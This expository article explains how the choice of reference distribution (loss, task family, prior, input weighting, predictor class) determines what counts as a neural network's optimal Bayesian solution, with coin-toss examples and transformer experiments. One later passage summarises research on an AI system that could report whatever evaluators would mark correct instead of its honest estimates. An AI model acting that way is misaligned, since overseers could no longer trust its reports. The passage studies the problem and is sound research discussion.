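# Choosing the reference distribution that defines a neural network's optimal solution

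## Explaining a network by the best solution to its task

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Because nobody picks the weights individually, the engineers who trained a network often cannot say why it gives the outputs it does. One way to find out is to look for a normative explanation, which derives what a system does from the best solution to a stated problem. This involves working out what an ideal solver would do and comparing that with what the network does. If the two agree, the network's answers can be explained by the fact that they are the right ones. The approach came to machine learning from the study of minds and brains, where David Marr and John R. Anderson developed the forms still in use.

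Marr, who worked on vision, distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing device in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982): what it computes and why, the algorithm and representation it uses, and the hardware that runs the algorithm. He called the top level the computational theory and illustrated it with a supermarket cash register. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what everyone expects of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are sorted into two piles and paid for separately, and returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. These conditions provably define addition, so the explanation doesn't need to mention gears or transistors. Marr thought it important that only one operation satisfies the conditions. He also hoped that work at this level would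 yield theories on which what a system computes is "optimal in some sense", though much depends on how "optimal" is defined.

Anderson turned the idea into a procedure, rational analysis, which he introduced in 1990. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives it in six steps: specify the goals of the system, build a formal model of the environment to which it is adapted, make minimal assumptions about computational limits, derive the optimal behaviour from all this, check it against the experimental literature, and go round again if the predictions are off. His best-known case is human memory. A psychologist of the usual kind would describe the processes that make one memory come to mind faster than another. Anderson asked how likely it is, given the pattern of demands the world makes, that a person will need a particular memory now, and derived from that how available the memory ought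 to be. About the mind itself he assumed only that memories become available one after another. The predictions, according to Anderson (1991), in *Is human cognition adaptive?*, flow from the statistics of the environment and not from any assumed structure of the mind. (Psychologists have argued ever since about how freely a theorist may choose the environment.)

Anderson's first step, specifying the system's goals, looks easy for a trained network. Its designers wrote the goal down as a loss function that scores every output during training, whereas we can only guess at a mind's goals. The model of the environment is harder to settle.

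The main alternative to this style of explanation is mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the components inside a network that produce a behaviour. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, review several such findings in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. One concerns induction heads, components that specialise in copying material from the input to the output. Another is a circuit, a group of components working together, that supplies the right name, Mary, to complete a sentence about John and Mary going to a store and John giving a drink to somebody.

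The two kinds of explanation can both be true of one network, since they answer different questions, and neither follows from the other. For example, Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. When experiments on human vision counted against it, they replaced it with a second algorithm but left the computational theory unchanged. Griffiths and colleagues also warn that a system that behaves like an ideal reasoner may not be carrying out the ideal reasoner's calculation, because quite different mechanisms could approximate the same answers. A successful normative explanation therefore leaves the mechanism open, but it lets us predict the network's behavior on untested inputs without examining its weights. Those predictions can fail when the mechanism reaches its limits, since, as Marr noted, different algorithms fail there in very different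 ways.

### A worked example with two coins

In prediction problems, "the best solution" has a precise meaning. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.3 and another that lands heads with probability 0.6. These values come from an example in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (Müller, Hollmann and Hutter, 2024). Someone draws a coin without showing which it is, tosses it three times, gets heads, heads, tails, and asks for the probability that the next toss lands heads.

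From here on, "task" means the hidden source of the data, which in this example is the coin that was drawn. The task family is the set of possible tasks. The prior is the probability of each task before seeing any data, which is 0.5 for each coin if the draw is fair. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a given task: $0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.063$ for the 0.3 coin and $0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.144$ for the 0.6 coin. Bayes' rule multiplies each task's prior by its likelihood and rescales the products to sum to one. The result is the posterior, the probability of each task given the data, which is about 0.30 for the 0.3 coin and 0.70 for the 0.6 coin.

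To predict the next toss, we average the two coins' probabilities of heads, weighting each by that coin's posterior probability: $0.30 \times 0.3 + 0.70 \times 0.6 \approx 0.51$. This average is called the posterior predictive. For someone who has seen only those three tosses, no other prediction does better on average, even though neither coin lands heads with probability 0.51.

If the bag is changed so that nine draws in ten produce the 0.3 coin, the posterior predictive drops to about 0.36, even though the tosses and the likelihoods are the same. Both this answer and the earlier one are optimal for the bag used to compute them.

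### From the training loss to the posterior predictive

The loss used in training is the reason to expect an ordinary network to approximate the posterior predictive, even though nobody builds Bayes' rule into it.

Write $x$ for the input (here the tosses so far) and $y$ for the outcome to be predicted (the next toss). Let $p(x,y)$ be the distribution that produces the training data, and $q(y|x)$ the probability that the network assigns to $y$ after seeing $x$. Training commonly uses the cross-entropy loss, which charges the network $-\log q(y|x)$ for the outcome that actually occurred: little if the network gave that outcome a high probability, a great deal if it gave it a low one. The expected loss is

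$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y \sim p}\left[-\log q(y|x)\right].$$

Hold one input $x$ fixed and rewrite the charge by adding and subtracting $\log p(y|x)$:

$$-\log q(y|x) = -\log p(y|x) + \log \frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}.$$

Then average both sides over the outcomes $y$ that follow this $x$. The first term on the right becomes the entropy of $p(\cdot|x)$, written $H$, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is even for someone who has the true probabilities. The second becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the network's, written $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. Averaging over inputs as well gives

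$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[H\big(p(\cdot|x)\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,q(\cdot|x)\big)\right].$$

The network cannot change the entropy term, which does not contain $q$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the loss reaches its minimum only if $q(y|x) = p(y|x)$ for every input that the data distribution can produce. After heads, heads, tails from the fair bag, the entropy is about 0.693 (with natural logarithms). A network that outputs 0.51 has this expected loss, while one that treats the likelier coin as certain and outputs 0.6 has an expected loss of about 0.710. Training tends to reduce the difference.

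It remains to say what $p(y|x)$ is when the data come from hidden tasks. Let $\ell$ stand for the task. Each training sequence arises by drawing a task from the prior $p(\ell)$ and then drawing data from that task, so

$$p(y|x) = \frac{\sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,p(x|\ell)\,p(y|\ell)}{\sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,p(x|\ell)} = \sum_{\ell} p(y|\ell)\,p(\ell|x),$$

and the right-hand side is the posterior predictive. (The formula assumes that the tosses are independent once the coin is known.) The network never sees a label that identifies the coin. It sees sequences and pays for bad predictions, and the cheapest predictions available are the ones an ideal Bayesian would make. The prior in this formula is simply the frequency with which tasks turn up in the data.

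A similar result holds when the outcome is a number and the loss is the squared error. For each $x$, the expected squared error is the variance of $y$ given $x$, which no predictor can reduce, plus the squared difference between the network's output and the mean of $y$ given $x$. The best output is therefore that mean, which is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution.

Müller and colleagues state three conditions under which training recovers the exact answer: infinite data, a network able to represent $p(y|x)$, and a training procedure that finds the optimum. Real training meets none of them perfectly. When training reuses a finite set of examples, the loss is an average over those examples rather than over the distribution they came from, and a large enough network can lower it by memorising them. A network may also be unable to represent the posterior. Müller and colleagues give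 the example of a transformer without positional information, which cannot count repeated inputs and so cannot match a posterior that depends on such a count. In their experiment on a mixture of sine curves and straight lines, further optimisation moved the network's predictions closer to the exact posterior predictive, but with diminishing returns.

The divergence is averaged over inputs, so a mistake on a common input adds far more to it than the same mistake on a rare one, and a mistake on an input that never occurs adds nothing. In *Bayesian models and neural networks*, Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant describe the effect of this on a very small network, with two hidden units, trained to perform Bayesian inference. The network did markedly better on problems whose answers followed the same distribution as in training than on other problems, whereas Bayes' rule would work equally well on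 both. A network with spare capacity has less need to sacrifice accuracy on rare inputs.

### In-context learning and the use of toy problems

The coin example has the form of in-context learning, in which a trained network adapts to examples in its input without changing its weights. This attracted attention in large language models. If such a model is given a few English words with their French translations, followed by one more English word, it will often supply the French, although it was trained only to predict the next piece of text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines in-context learning by the formula $\hat{y} = T_\theta(C, x)$, where $C$ is the set of examples in the context, $x$ is the new query, and $\theta$ stands for the weights, which stay fixed. The weights hold a general procedure acquired in training. Whatever the network extracts from the current examples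 exists only in its activations, the temporary values it computes on the way to an answer.

The same derivation applies when the input is the context together with the query. If a network trains on many tasks and cannot tell in advance which one it faces, its target is the posterior predictive. Researchers call this amortised inference because the network learns how to do the inference during training, and each new context then needs only a single pass through it.

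Zhao observes that, for any finite set of examples, there may be many functions that fit all of them but disagree about the query. Even the best network therefore needs a prior to choose among these functions or average over them, and a trained network acquires that prior in training.

To test whether a network really approximates the posterior predictive, one has to know the posterior predictive, and for ordinary text nobody does. That is why so much of the evidence comes from small synthetic tasks. The experimenter writes the program that generates the data, so the task family and the prior are available exactly. Linear regression is the favourite. Each task is a hidden vector $w$, each example pairs an input $x_i$ with $y_i = x_i^\top w$ plus noise, and the network has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. If the entries of $w$ come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$,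 and the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, then the optimal prediction has a closed form:

$$\hat{y} = x^\top (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top \mathbf{y}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs in the context and $\mathbf{y}$ lists their outputs. Statisticians have long used this formula under the name of ridge regression. The term $\lambda$ pulls the estimate of $w$ towards zero, and pulls harder when the noise is large compared with the spread of the tasks.

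Müller and colleagues got an exact answer in another way, by making the task family finite. In one of their experiments, every task is a sine curve of fixed height and wavelength, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each point. The tasks differ only in how far the curve is shifted sideways, and there are 101 possible shifts. The posterior predictive is therefore a weighted sum of 101 terms, which a computer can evaluate immediately. They trained a transformer on contexts of 1 to 100 points and compared its predictions with the exact ones. In most of the situations they tried, the network stayed close to the exact posterior.

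A known optimum also helps experimenters interpret a network's mistakes. Even an ideal predictor errs when the context is short or noisy, so a wrong answer alone shows little. With the exact posterior predictive, an experimenter can separate the error that any predictor would have made from the error specific to the network. These experiments are less realistic, however, because the networks are small and the data consist only of sine curves or lines.

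The derivation started from $p$, but we have not specified where $p$ comes from. The reference distribution is the distribution relative to which a solution counts as optimal. Suppose that whoever filled the bag with two coins had picked them at random from a large box in which every chance of heads between 0 and 1 was equally common. The best answer after heads, heads, tails is 0.51 relative to the bag and 0.6 relative to the box. Both distributions truly describe where the training data came from. One could also weight either of them towards simpler tasks, or ask only for the best answer that the network's architecture can compute. The rules of a shop's bill single out addition, but a trained network's history does not single out one distribution in the same way, so we still need to ask what fixes the reference distribution.

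## What must be fixed before a solution can be called optimal

After reviewing research on whether people judge what they see and hear optimally, Rahnev and Denison (2018) concluded in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* that optimality is "impossible to define in the abstract". They argue that a researcher has to specify the probability of each sensory response given each stimulus, the prior probability of each stimulus, the penalty for each mistake, and the rule that combines these into a decision.

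Calling a network's solution optimal requires fixing a loss, a task family, a prior over that family, a weighting of the inputs, and a class of allowed predictors. Changing any of these can change which solution is optimal, even if the network and its training data stay the same.

The loss is the easiest to identify, because the network's designers wrote it, but it still affects which forecast is best. For the fair bag with the 0.3 and 0.6 coins, the best forecast after heads, heads, tails is 0.51 under both squared error and cross-entropy. If the loss is instead the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, the expected loss of a forecast $q$ is about $0.51 - 0.02q$. This decreases as $q$ rises to 1, so the best forecast is certainty of heads.

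The task family contains every source that could have produced the data, and the probability of any particular data under each source. If it contains only coins, the order of the tosses does not matter, and twenty tosses that alternate between heads and tails give no reason to expect the pattern to continue. If it also contains a machine that always alternates, even with a prior probability of one in a hundred, the same twenty tosses make it almost certain that the pattern will continue.

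We saw that the prior matters in the lopsided bag, where nine draws in ten produced the 0.3 coin. One can reduce its influence by minimising worst-case regret instead of average loss. Regret is the gap between a predictor's loss and the loss of someone who knows the task. Before any toss, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is 0.45 for the fair bag and 0.33 for the lopsided one, while the forecast with the smallest worst-case regret is about 0.45 for both. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) contrasts these two aims for agents that learn from rewards. Ordinary training maximises expected reward over a fixed distribution of situations. The alternative uses an adversary that keeps changing the situations to maximise the agent's regret.

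The weighting of inputs is how much each context counts towards the total loss. It doesn't affect the optimal solution for a predictor that can treat every context separately, provided every context has some weight. *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data* accordingly defines a Bayes-optimal rule as one that minimises the expected loss for every possible measurement, without mentioning how often each occurs. But a less flexible predictor has to compromise between contexts, so its best forecast depends on their weights. With the fair bag, the right forecast is 0.50 after a single head and 0.41 after a single tail. A predictor that must give the same number in both contexts should forecast 0.45 if the contexts occur at their natural rates, and 0.49 if the training data contain nine contexts with a head for every one with a tail.

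The last thing to fix is the class of allowed predictors. *The Bayesian brain*, a chapter of the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, shows why this matters with an experiment in which people see a marble from one of two urns and estimate which urn it came from. Their estimates move in the right direction but not far enough, which is an error if any estimate is allowed. The chapter then limits how far the estimates can move from the prior on average. The best rule within that limit is Bayes' rule with the likelihood raised to a power below one, so a weak reaction becomes optimal. With a power of one half, the answer to heads, heads, tails would be 0.48 instead of 0.51.

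### Six references for one network

Even with the loss settled, a single trained network leaves several choices open. A small model of text can define some of them exactly. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) fixes a vocabulary of $K$ words and draws $D$ topics at random. A topic is a list of probabilities for the words, and every such list is equally likely. Each document consists of $T$ words drawn independently from one of the $D$ topics. The network trains on $N$ documents to predict each next word. If the vocabulary has only two words, a topic is a coin, the $D$ topics are the coins in the bag, and the range of possible topics is the box from which the bag was filled.

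One candidate is the training-task distribution, known exactly. Its optimum is the memorising predictor, which averages over the $D$ topics:

$$M(a \mid x) = \sum_{z=1}^{D} p(z \mid x)\, p_z(a).$$

Here $p_z(a)$ is the probability of word $a$ under topic $z$, and $p(z \mid x)$ is the posterior probability of topic $z$ given the words so far, $x$. The case for this reference is strong because no predictor has a lower expected loss on new documents about the training topics, and a flexible, well-trained network must converge to this reference as the data grow without limit. Cagnetta and Christensen prefer to call the predictor "specialised". They think "memorising" is misleading because the predictor stores the $D$ topics, not the $N$ documents.

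No network receives the topics themselves, however. It has to work them out from documents, so one might instead use the same tasks as they can be learned from a finite corpus. Cagnetta and Christensen define this reference through a Bayesian learner that starts with $K$, $D$ and the rule for drawing topics, and then sees the $N$ documents. It averages the memorising predictor over all possible sets of topics, giving more weight to the sets that fit the documents and the current context better. For a large corpus, its expected loss exceeds that of the memorising predictor by about

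$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}$$

per word. The numerator counts the free probabilities in the topics, and $NT$ is the number of words in the corpus. With 512 topics, 32 words and documents of 128 words, 1,280 documents leave an excess of about 0.05, and ten times as many leave about 0.005. Averaged over the draw of the topics, no method does better with the same corpus. This reference therefore separates a network's avoidable mistakes from those due to a shortage of data.

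The generating distribution is the wider distribution from which the topics came. Its optimum, the generalising predictor, has a very simple form here:

$$G(a \mid x) = \frac{c_a + 1}{t + K},$$

where $c_a$ counts how often word $a$ has appeared among the $t$ words so far. The formula does not involve the training topics at all. It gives the best predictions for a document on a topic that never occurred in training, which is a good reason to use it if the point of the network is to adapt to new tasks. On the training topics it does worse than the memorising predictor. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, define the same pair of predictors for linear regression and for a classification task, so the choice between them is not peculiar to models of text. (The finite-corpus learner lies between the two: with no documents it makes the same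 predictions as $G$, and with unlimited documents it approaches $M$.)

Training data may poorly represent the distribution that the designers intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a simulated world. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes such failures to underspecification, meaning that several goals lead to the same behavior on the training data but different behavior on new data.

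More careful feedback does not always remove the ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers want it to report its own best estimates, including whether the sun was shining, which they cannot check directly. The system could instead give whatever answer the evaluators would mark as correct. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both policies can earn full marks, although they differ wherever the evaluators would be wrong. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest policy. The intended distribution is still an attractive reference because it represents what the system is for, but the training data may not distinguish it from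 the alternatives.

One can also put the prior on predictors instead of tasks. Networks have a simplicity bias, meaning they tend to learn simple functions rather than complex ones that fit equally well. A prior can represent this bias by giving simpler predictors higher probability. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that learning the generalising predictor can then be optimal even when the memorising predictor has lower training loss. This reference is therefore useful for explaining networks that could apparently reach a lower training loss but don't.

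Finally, the constrained optimum is the predictor with the lowest expected loss among those the architecture can compute with some setting of its weights. This definition has the advantage of requiring only what the architecture can compute, but it is incomplete until we specify the distribution over which the expected loss is taken.

### Two coins, or every coin

Two reference distributions for coin tosses can differ greatly. One predictor's prior contains only two equally likely coins, with probabilities of heads 0.2 and 0.8. Another's is uniform over every probability from 0 to 1. Both priors could apply to the same network if someone drew two coins from the uniform prior, got 0.2 and 0.8, and trained the network only on those. The two-coin prior would then be the training-task distribution, and the uniform prior would be the generating distribution.

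Suppose the context contains $h$ heads in $n$ tosses. Each head is four times as probable under the 0.8 coin as under the 0.2 coin, and each tail is four times less probable. Since the prior odds are even, the posterior odds in favour of the 0.8 coin are

$$\frac{0.8^{h}\,0.2^{\,n-h}}{0.2^{h}\,0.8^{\,n-h}} = 4^{h-(n-h)} = 4^{2h-n}.$$

The odds depend only on the surplus of heads over tails. After 55 heads in 100 tosses the surplus is 10, so the odds are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576 to 1. The predicted probability of heads is then 0.80 to within a millionth.

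For the uniform prior, the sum over tasks becomes an integral over the coin's unknown probability of heads, $\theta$:

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{h+1}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\theta} = \frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

This is the two-word case of the formula for $G$. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, it gives $56/102$, or about 0.55. The two predictors compare as follows on other contexts.

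| Context | Coins of 0.2 or 0.8 | Every coin equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 50 heads in 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 51 heads in 100 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 55 heads in 100 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 80 heads in 100 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The forecast of 0.80 after 55 heads follows from the two-coin prior. In 100 flips, the 0.8 coin gives 80 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and the chance of exactly 55 is about one in a hundred million. For the 0.2 coin, the chance is a million times smaller. Bayes' rule compares the coins only with each other, so nearly all the probability goes to the 0.8 coin even though it fits the data very poorly. Under the uniform prior, 55 heads is unsurprising, since every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely.

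If a network is tested on fresh sequences from the two coins it saw in training, most contexts of 100 tosses will contain around 20 or 80 heads. At exactly 80, the forecasts differ by only 0.006. Switching from the two-coin prior to the uniform one adds about 0.005 to the expected loss on the next toss, averaged over all the counts that a 0.8 coin produces. That loss is about 0.50 even for someone who knows the coin. Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on both priors in *Learning Source Structure* and put the total difference between the two exact predictors at 2.29 bits over 256 tosses.

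With enough test sequences, an experimenter could detect a difference of that size. But trained networks are only approximately optimal, and their errors can be just as large, so a good match on typical training data is weak evidence for one of these references over the other. A few contexts with 55 heads would be far more informative, but they almost never occur unless someone constructs them. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes a similar point about networks in general. The training distribution may not specify a unique solution, and solutions with similarly low loss can behave differently outside that distribution.

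### Predicting a network and grading it

Suppose the network does output 0.80 after 55 heads. The two-coin prior predicted this and the uniform prior did not, so the two-coin prior better describes the network's behavior on this input. Whether 0.80 was a good answer depends on which coins we want the network to handle. It was a good answer if the coin came from the bag, however unusual the tosses, but 0.55 would have been better if someone took a new coin from the box. Measuring the network more precisely can't settle this, because the measurements don't show which coins we want it to handle.

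Psychologists distinguish the same two questions. UC Irvine's *Bayesian Models of Cognition Revisited* (2016), the abstract of a talk by Sean Tauber, contrasts Bayesian models that serve as a standard of optimality with Bayesian models that only describe how people think. A descriptive model can use whatever prior makes it accurate, whether or not that prior is sensible. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, goes further and argues that such models cannot show that people are rational in the Bayesian sense, mainly because the models rely on approximations. If he is right, this holds even when a model fits behaviour very well.

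Confusing the two questions can make researchers seem to disagree about facts when they are applying different standards to the same outputs. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, some researchers who found networks behaving like the generalising predictor called the behaviour "non-Bayesian" because it is not optimal for the training-task distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is optimal for the generating distribution, and that researchers should ask under what assumptions the behaviour is Bayesian.

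There is no neutral way to choose the standard for grading performance. Rahnev and Denison discuss this problem for perception experiments, where experimenters usually judge people against the prior built into the experiment. That may be too strict if a lifetime of experience has fixed a different prior. Counting only avoidable mistakes seems fairer, but it is often hard to tell which mistakes those are. If people may assume anything and only their final decision rule is judged, then someone who shuts their eyes and answers at random has to count as optimal.

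Similar trade-offs apply to networks. Judging a network against the exact training topics penalizes it for lacking information that its corpus may not have contained. The finite-corpus learner allows for that, and the constrained optimum allows for the limits of the architecture, but each allowance makes a poor result easier to excuse.

The agent that ignored the coin shows why a good standard for grading can be a bad predictor. The agent clearly failed relative to the intended distribution, in which the coin could be anywhere, but we would have wrongly predicted from that distribution that it would find the coin. Relative to the training distribution, the agent performed perfectly. But going to the coin and going to its usual place worked equally well throughout training, so we could not have predicted from that distribution which the agent would do once the coin moved.

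## What an optimal predictor implies for unfamiliar inputs

Whether a reference distribution implies anything about an unfamiliar input depends on the probability it gives to that input. For an input $x$, the optimal forecast is

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)}.$$

The formula has a definite value whenever $p(x)$ is above zero, however small. If $p(x)$ is exactly zero, the numerator is also zero and the formula is undefined.

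In the earlier example, a network is trained only on coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8. Very rarely, the 0.8 coin will give 55 heads in 100 tosses. This context still comes from a task inside the family, and 0.80 remains the best forecast.

A coin with a 0.55 chance of heads, which is outside the family, could easily give the same 55 heads. The reference would still imply a forecast of 0.80, because the calculation uses only the tosses. That forecast would be poor for this coin, and more tosses wouldn't improve it.

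Suppose the network receives each toss as a number, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and someone enters 0.5. Neither coin can produce this input, so the reference distribution implies nothing about the network's output for it.

Minimising the training loss does little to make a network optimal in these situations, because they almost never occur in training. If the network's forecasts are still close to optimal, that is because of how it generalises from the contexts it was trained on. Only experiments can show how close they are.

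### Transformers against an exact Bayesian predictor

Feder and Urbanke built six kinds of source for which they could compute the optimal predictor, and drew fresh parameters for every training sequence. The training tasks therefore represent the whole family, so the training-task distribution is practically the same as the generating distribution, leaving one obvious reference distribution to test.

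The simplest sources are coins. The others are Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current symbol. Such a source amounts to a table with one row of probabilities per symbol. With 64 symbols the table is large, but the rows have something in common that a good predictor can use:

- In a product source, each symbol stands for a pair of values, and the two values follow separate chains. With eight possible values each, a predictor can learn two 8-by-8 tables instead of one 64-by-64 table. The code that assigns symbols to pairs is the same in every sequence.
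- A smaller version, with 16 symbols, has a new hidden code in each sequence.
- In a shared-base source, every row is a distorted copy of one underlying list of symbol frequencies, so what follows one symbol is evidence about what follows another.
- In a uniform-base source, the underlying list is flat and known, so there is no such list to learn from the other rows.
- The last condition mixes the three 64-symbol families and leaves the predictor to work out which one it faces.

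A setting called depth controls how uneven the rows are. At depth 0, every row of a shared-base source equals the underlying list. Greater depth concentrates each row on fewer symbols.

To compute the reference, Feder and Urbanke average the probability of a whole sequence over all parameters $\theta$, weighted by their prior $\pi$:

$$Q(x) = \int P_\theta(x)\,\pi(d\theta).$$

The forecast for the next symbol $b$ is then $Q(xb)/Q(x)$, the probability of the sequence with $b$ added divided by its probability without it. For coins, there is a simple formula. For the rows of a table, the average reduces to a one-dimensional integral that can be evaluated on a grid. The hidden code requires a sum over all 259,459,200 distinct codes. For long shared-base sequences, Feder and Urbanke had to use random sampling, and they ran it twice for each sequence to check the numerical error.

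The transformers had two to eight layers and up to 26 million weights. Feder and Urbanke measured the models' regret in bits per symbol relative to a predictor that has the true parameters.

The first test was whether networks learn the prior. On fresh sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, a network trained on just those two had a total loss 2.293 bits lower over 256 tosses than one trained on coins of every bias. The corresponding exact predictors differ by 2.290 bits, and each figure has a standard error of 0.015. The difference would have been zero if both networks had only counted heads and ignored which coins were common in training. These sequences are typical of training, so the result doesn't show how the networks handle unfamiliar ones.

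Harder sources needed larger networks. With the hidden code, two training runs of two-layer networks still had regrets of 0.143 and 0.134 bits after 1,024 symbols. A Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs did slightly better, at 0.124. Eight-layer networks with four times as much training data reached 0.040, close to the optimal 0.038.

### Four tests after training

Feder and Urbanke then fixed the weights and worked out how the Bayesian predictor would respond in four more situations, two of which use sources outside the training family.

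In the first, they took product sources and randomly permuted the 64 labels. A predictor that still reads the labels with the old code sees two values that no longer follow separate chains. The best it can do with separate chains leaves a regret of

$$R_\infty = H(U'|U) + H(V'|V) - H(U',V'|U,V),$$

where $U$ and $V$ are the current values under the old code, $U'$ and $V'$ are the next ones, and $H$ is the entropy. The formula measures the predictable structure that two separate chains can't represent. At depth 4 it comes to 2.237 bits, which is the limit for an endless sequence. After 1,024 symbols the exact predictor's regret was 2.299 bits and the two-layer transformer's was 2.309. On correctly labelled sequences the same transformer had a regret of only 0.066.

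The prediction would have failed if the transformer had stopped using the pairs and counted each of the 64 symbols separately, because its regret would eventually have fallen towards zero. Its regret stayed near the Bayesian value, so the network was apparently still using the pair structure from training. The match was worse earlier in the sequence. After 32 symbols, regret was above the Bayesian value by 0.209 bits for the two-layer network and 0.062 bits for a four-layer network.

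In the next test, the labels were correct, but after 256 symbols Feder and Urbanke replaced the table of one chain, or of both, without signaling the change. The Bayesian predictor assumes that sources never change, so it keeps averaging old evidence with new. Because it forecasts the two chains separately, replacing both tables should add exactly twice as much regret as replacing one. After 1,024 symbols at depth 4, replacing one table had added about 0.173 bits to the transformer's regret, and replacing both had added 0.350, compared with the 0.345 expected from doubling.

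This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The 0.345 is twice the network's own measured value, not a value derived from the prior. As Feder and Urbanke point out, any predictor that treats the two chains separately and symmetrically would show the doubling. So the test could have refuted little more than the idea that the network treats the chains separately. Comparing total regret is a stricter test, because a network that discounted old evidence would have recovered sooner. With both tables replaced, the transformer's regret was 0.416 bits and the exact predictor's was 0.417.

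The other two tests use sources from within the family. One measures predictions made just after a symbol appears for the first time, when the sequence contains no examples of what follows it. In a shared-base source, the other rows still help. After 64 symbols at depth 1, the exact predictor beat a uniform guess by 0.799 bits, and an eight-layer transformer beat it by 0.793 bits. In the uniform-base source, the other rows don't help, and a transformer trained on that source stayed within about 0.0005 bits of the uniform guess. A network that always favoured frequent symbols would have failed this part; a simple predictor based on symbol counts did 0.337 bits worse than the uniform guess.

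The last test concerns copying, which means raising the probability of whatever followed the current symbol earlier. Feder and Urbanke trained pairs of networks, one on normal sequences and one on shuffled sequences, from which the second network could learn only frequencies. The difference between their losses measures how much a network gains from the order of the symbols. For the Bayesian figure, they compared the exact predictor with one that uses only frequencies. At depth 3, after 64 symbols, using the order reduced the loss by 0.262 bits for the exact predictor and 0.263 for the transformer. A network that never learned to copy would have shown no reduction. At depth 0 the order carries no information, so looking for patterns in it can only make predictions worse. It did raise the transformers' loss, as predicted, but after 32 symbols the increase was 0.067 and 0.061 bits in the two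 runs, about twice the Bayesian 0.031.

### Coins outside the family

In an appendix to the paper, Feder and Urbanke return to coins and find clearer departures from the reference. They took the network trained on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins and tested it on a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads. The exact Bayesian predictor soon settles on 0.2, the closer of the two, and its regret approaches 0.151 bits per toss and stays there. After 256 tosses the network's regret was 0.130, about the same as for a constant forecast of 0.21. The network's forecasts were therefore close to the Bayesian predictor's, but slightly better for this coin.

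By that point a 0.4 coin has typically given about 102 heads, eight standard deviations more than a 0.2 coin gives on average. The 1.28 million training sequences almost certainly included none with about that many heads. The 0.4 coin is an ordinary case for the network trained on every bias, and that network's regret on it differed from the exact value by only about 0.00001 bits.

The two-coin network departed further from the reference when the coin's probability of heads changed from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses. For the exact predictor, each new head cancels one earlier tail, so its forecast typically stays near 0.2 until there are about as many new tosses as old ones. During this time, the exact predictor loses about 1.2 bits per toss. The network's forecasts moved towards 0.8 sooner, and after 228 tosses its regret was 0.174 bits lower than the exact predictor's.

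All these experiments use synthetic sources with at most 64 symbols, and some of the smaller networks had only one training run. In the hidden-code and shared-base comparisons, the largest networks also had more training and a different schedule, so these figures don't isolate the effect of size. Feder and Urbanke caution that matching the Bayesian loss does not establish that a transformer computes a posterior.

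### Forecasts that match no task in the family

An optimal predictor can produce forecasts unlike anything in its training data, because it averages over tasks. Müller and colleagues showed this with transformers trained on noisy points from simple curves. One network was trained only on step functions, which are flat except for a single jump, yet its predictions were smooth. Many step functions with jumps in different places could have produced the points, and their average rises gradually.

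Müller and colleagues then took the network trained on shifted sine curves and gave it points from a curve of a different wavelength. It predicted an almost flat line. The exact posterior predictive is nearly flat too, so this prediction is not a failure. Because the points leave the shift very uncertain, the peaks of some possible curves cancel the troughs of others.

Müller and colleagues also trained a network on a mixture of level sine curves and straight sloping lines. Given points from a gently sloping sine curve, it predicted a sloping wave, although no training task had that shape. The exact posterior predictive has this shape too, because it gives weight to both sines and lines. Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues had argued in 2023 that networks do not generalise in this way. As the slope increased, however, the eight best networks all made the wave larger than it is in the exact posterior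 predictive, which Müller and colleagues attribute to a bias of the architecture.

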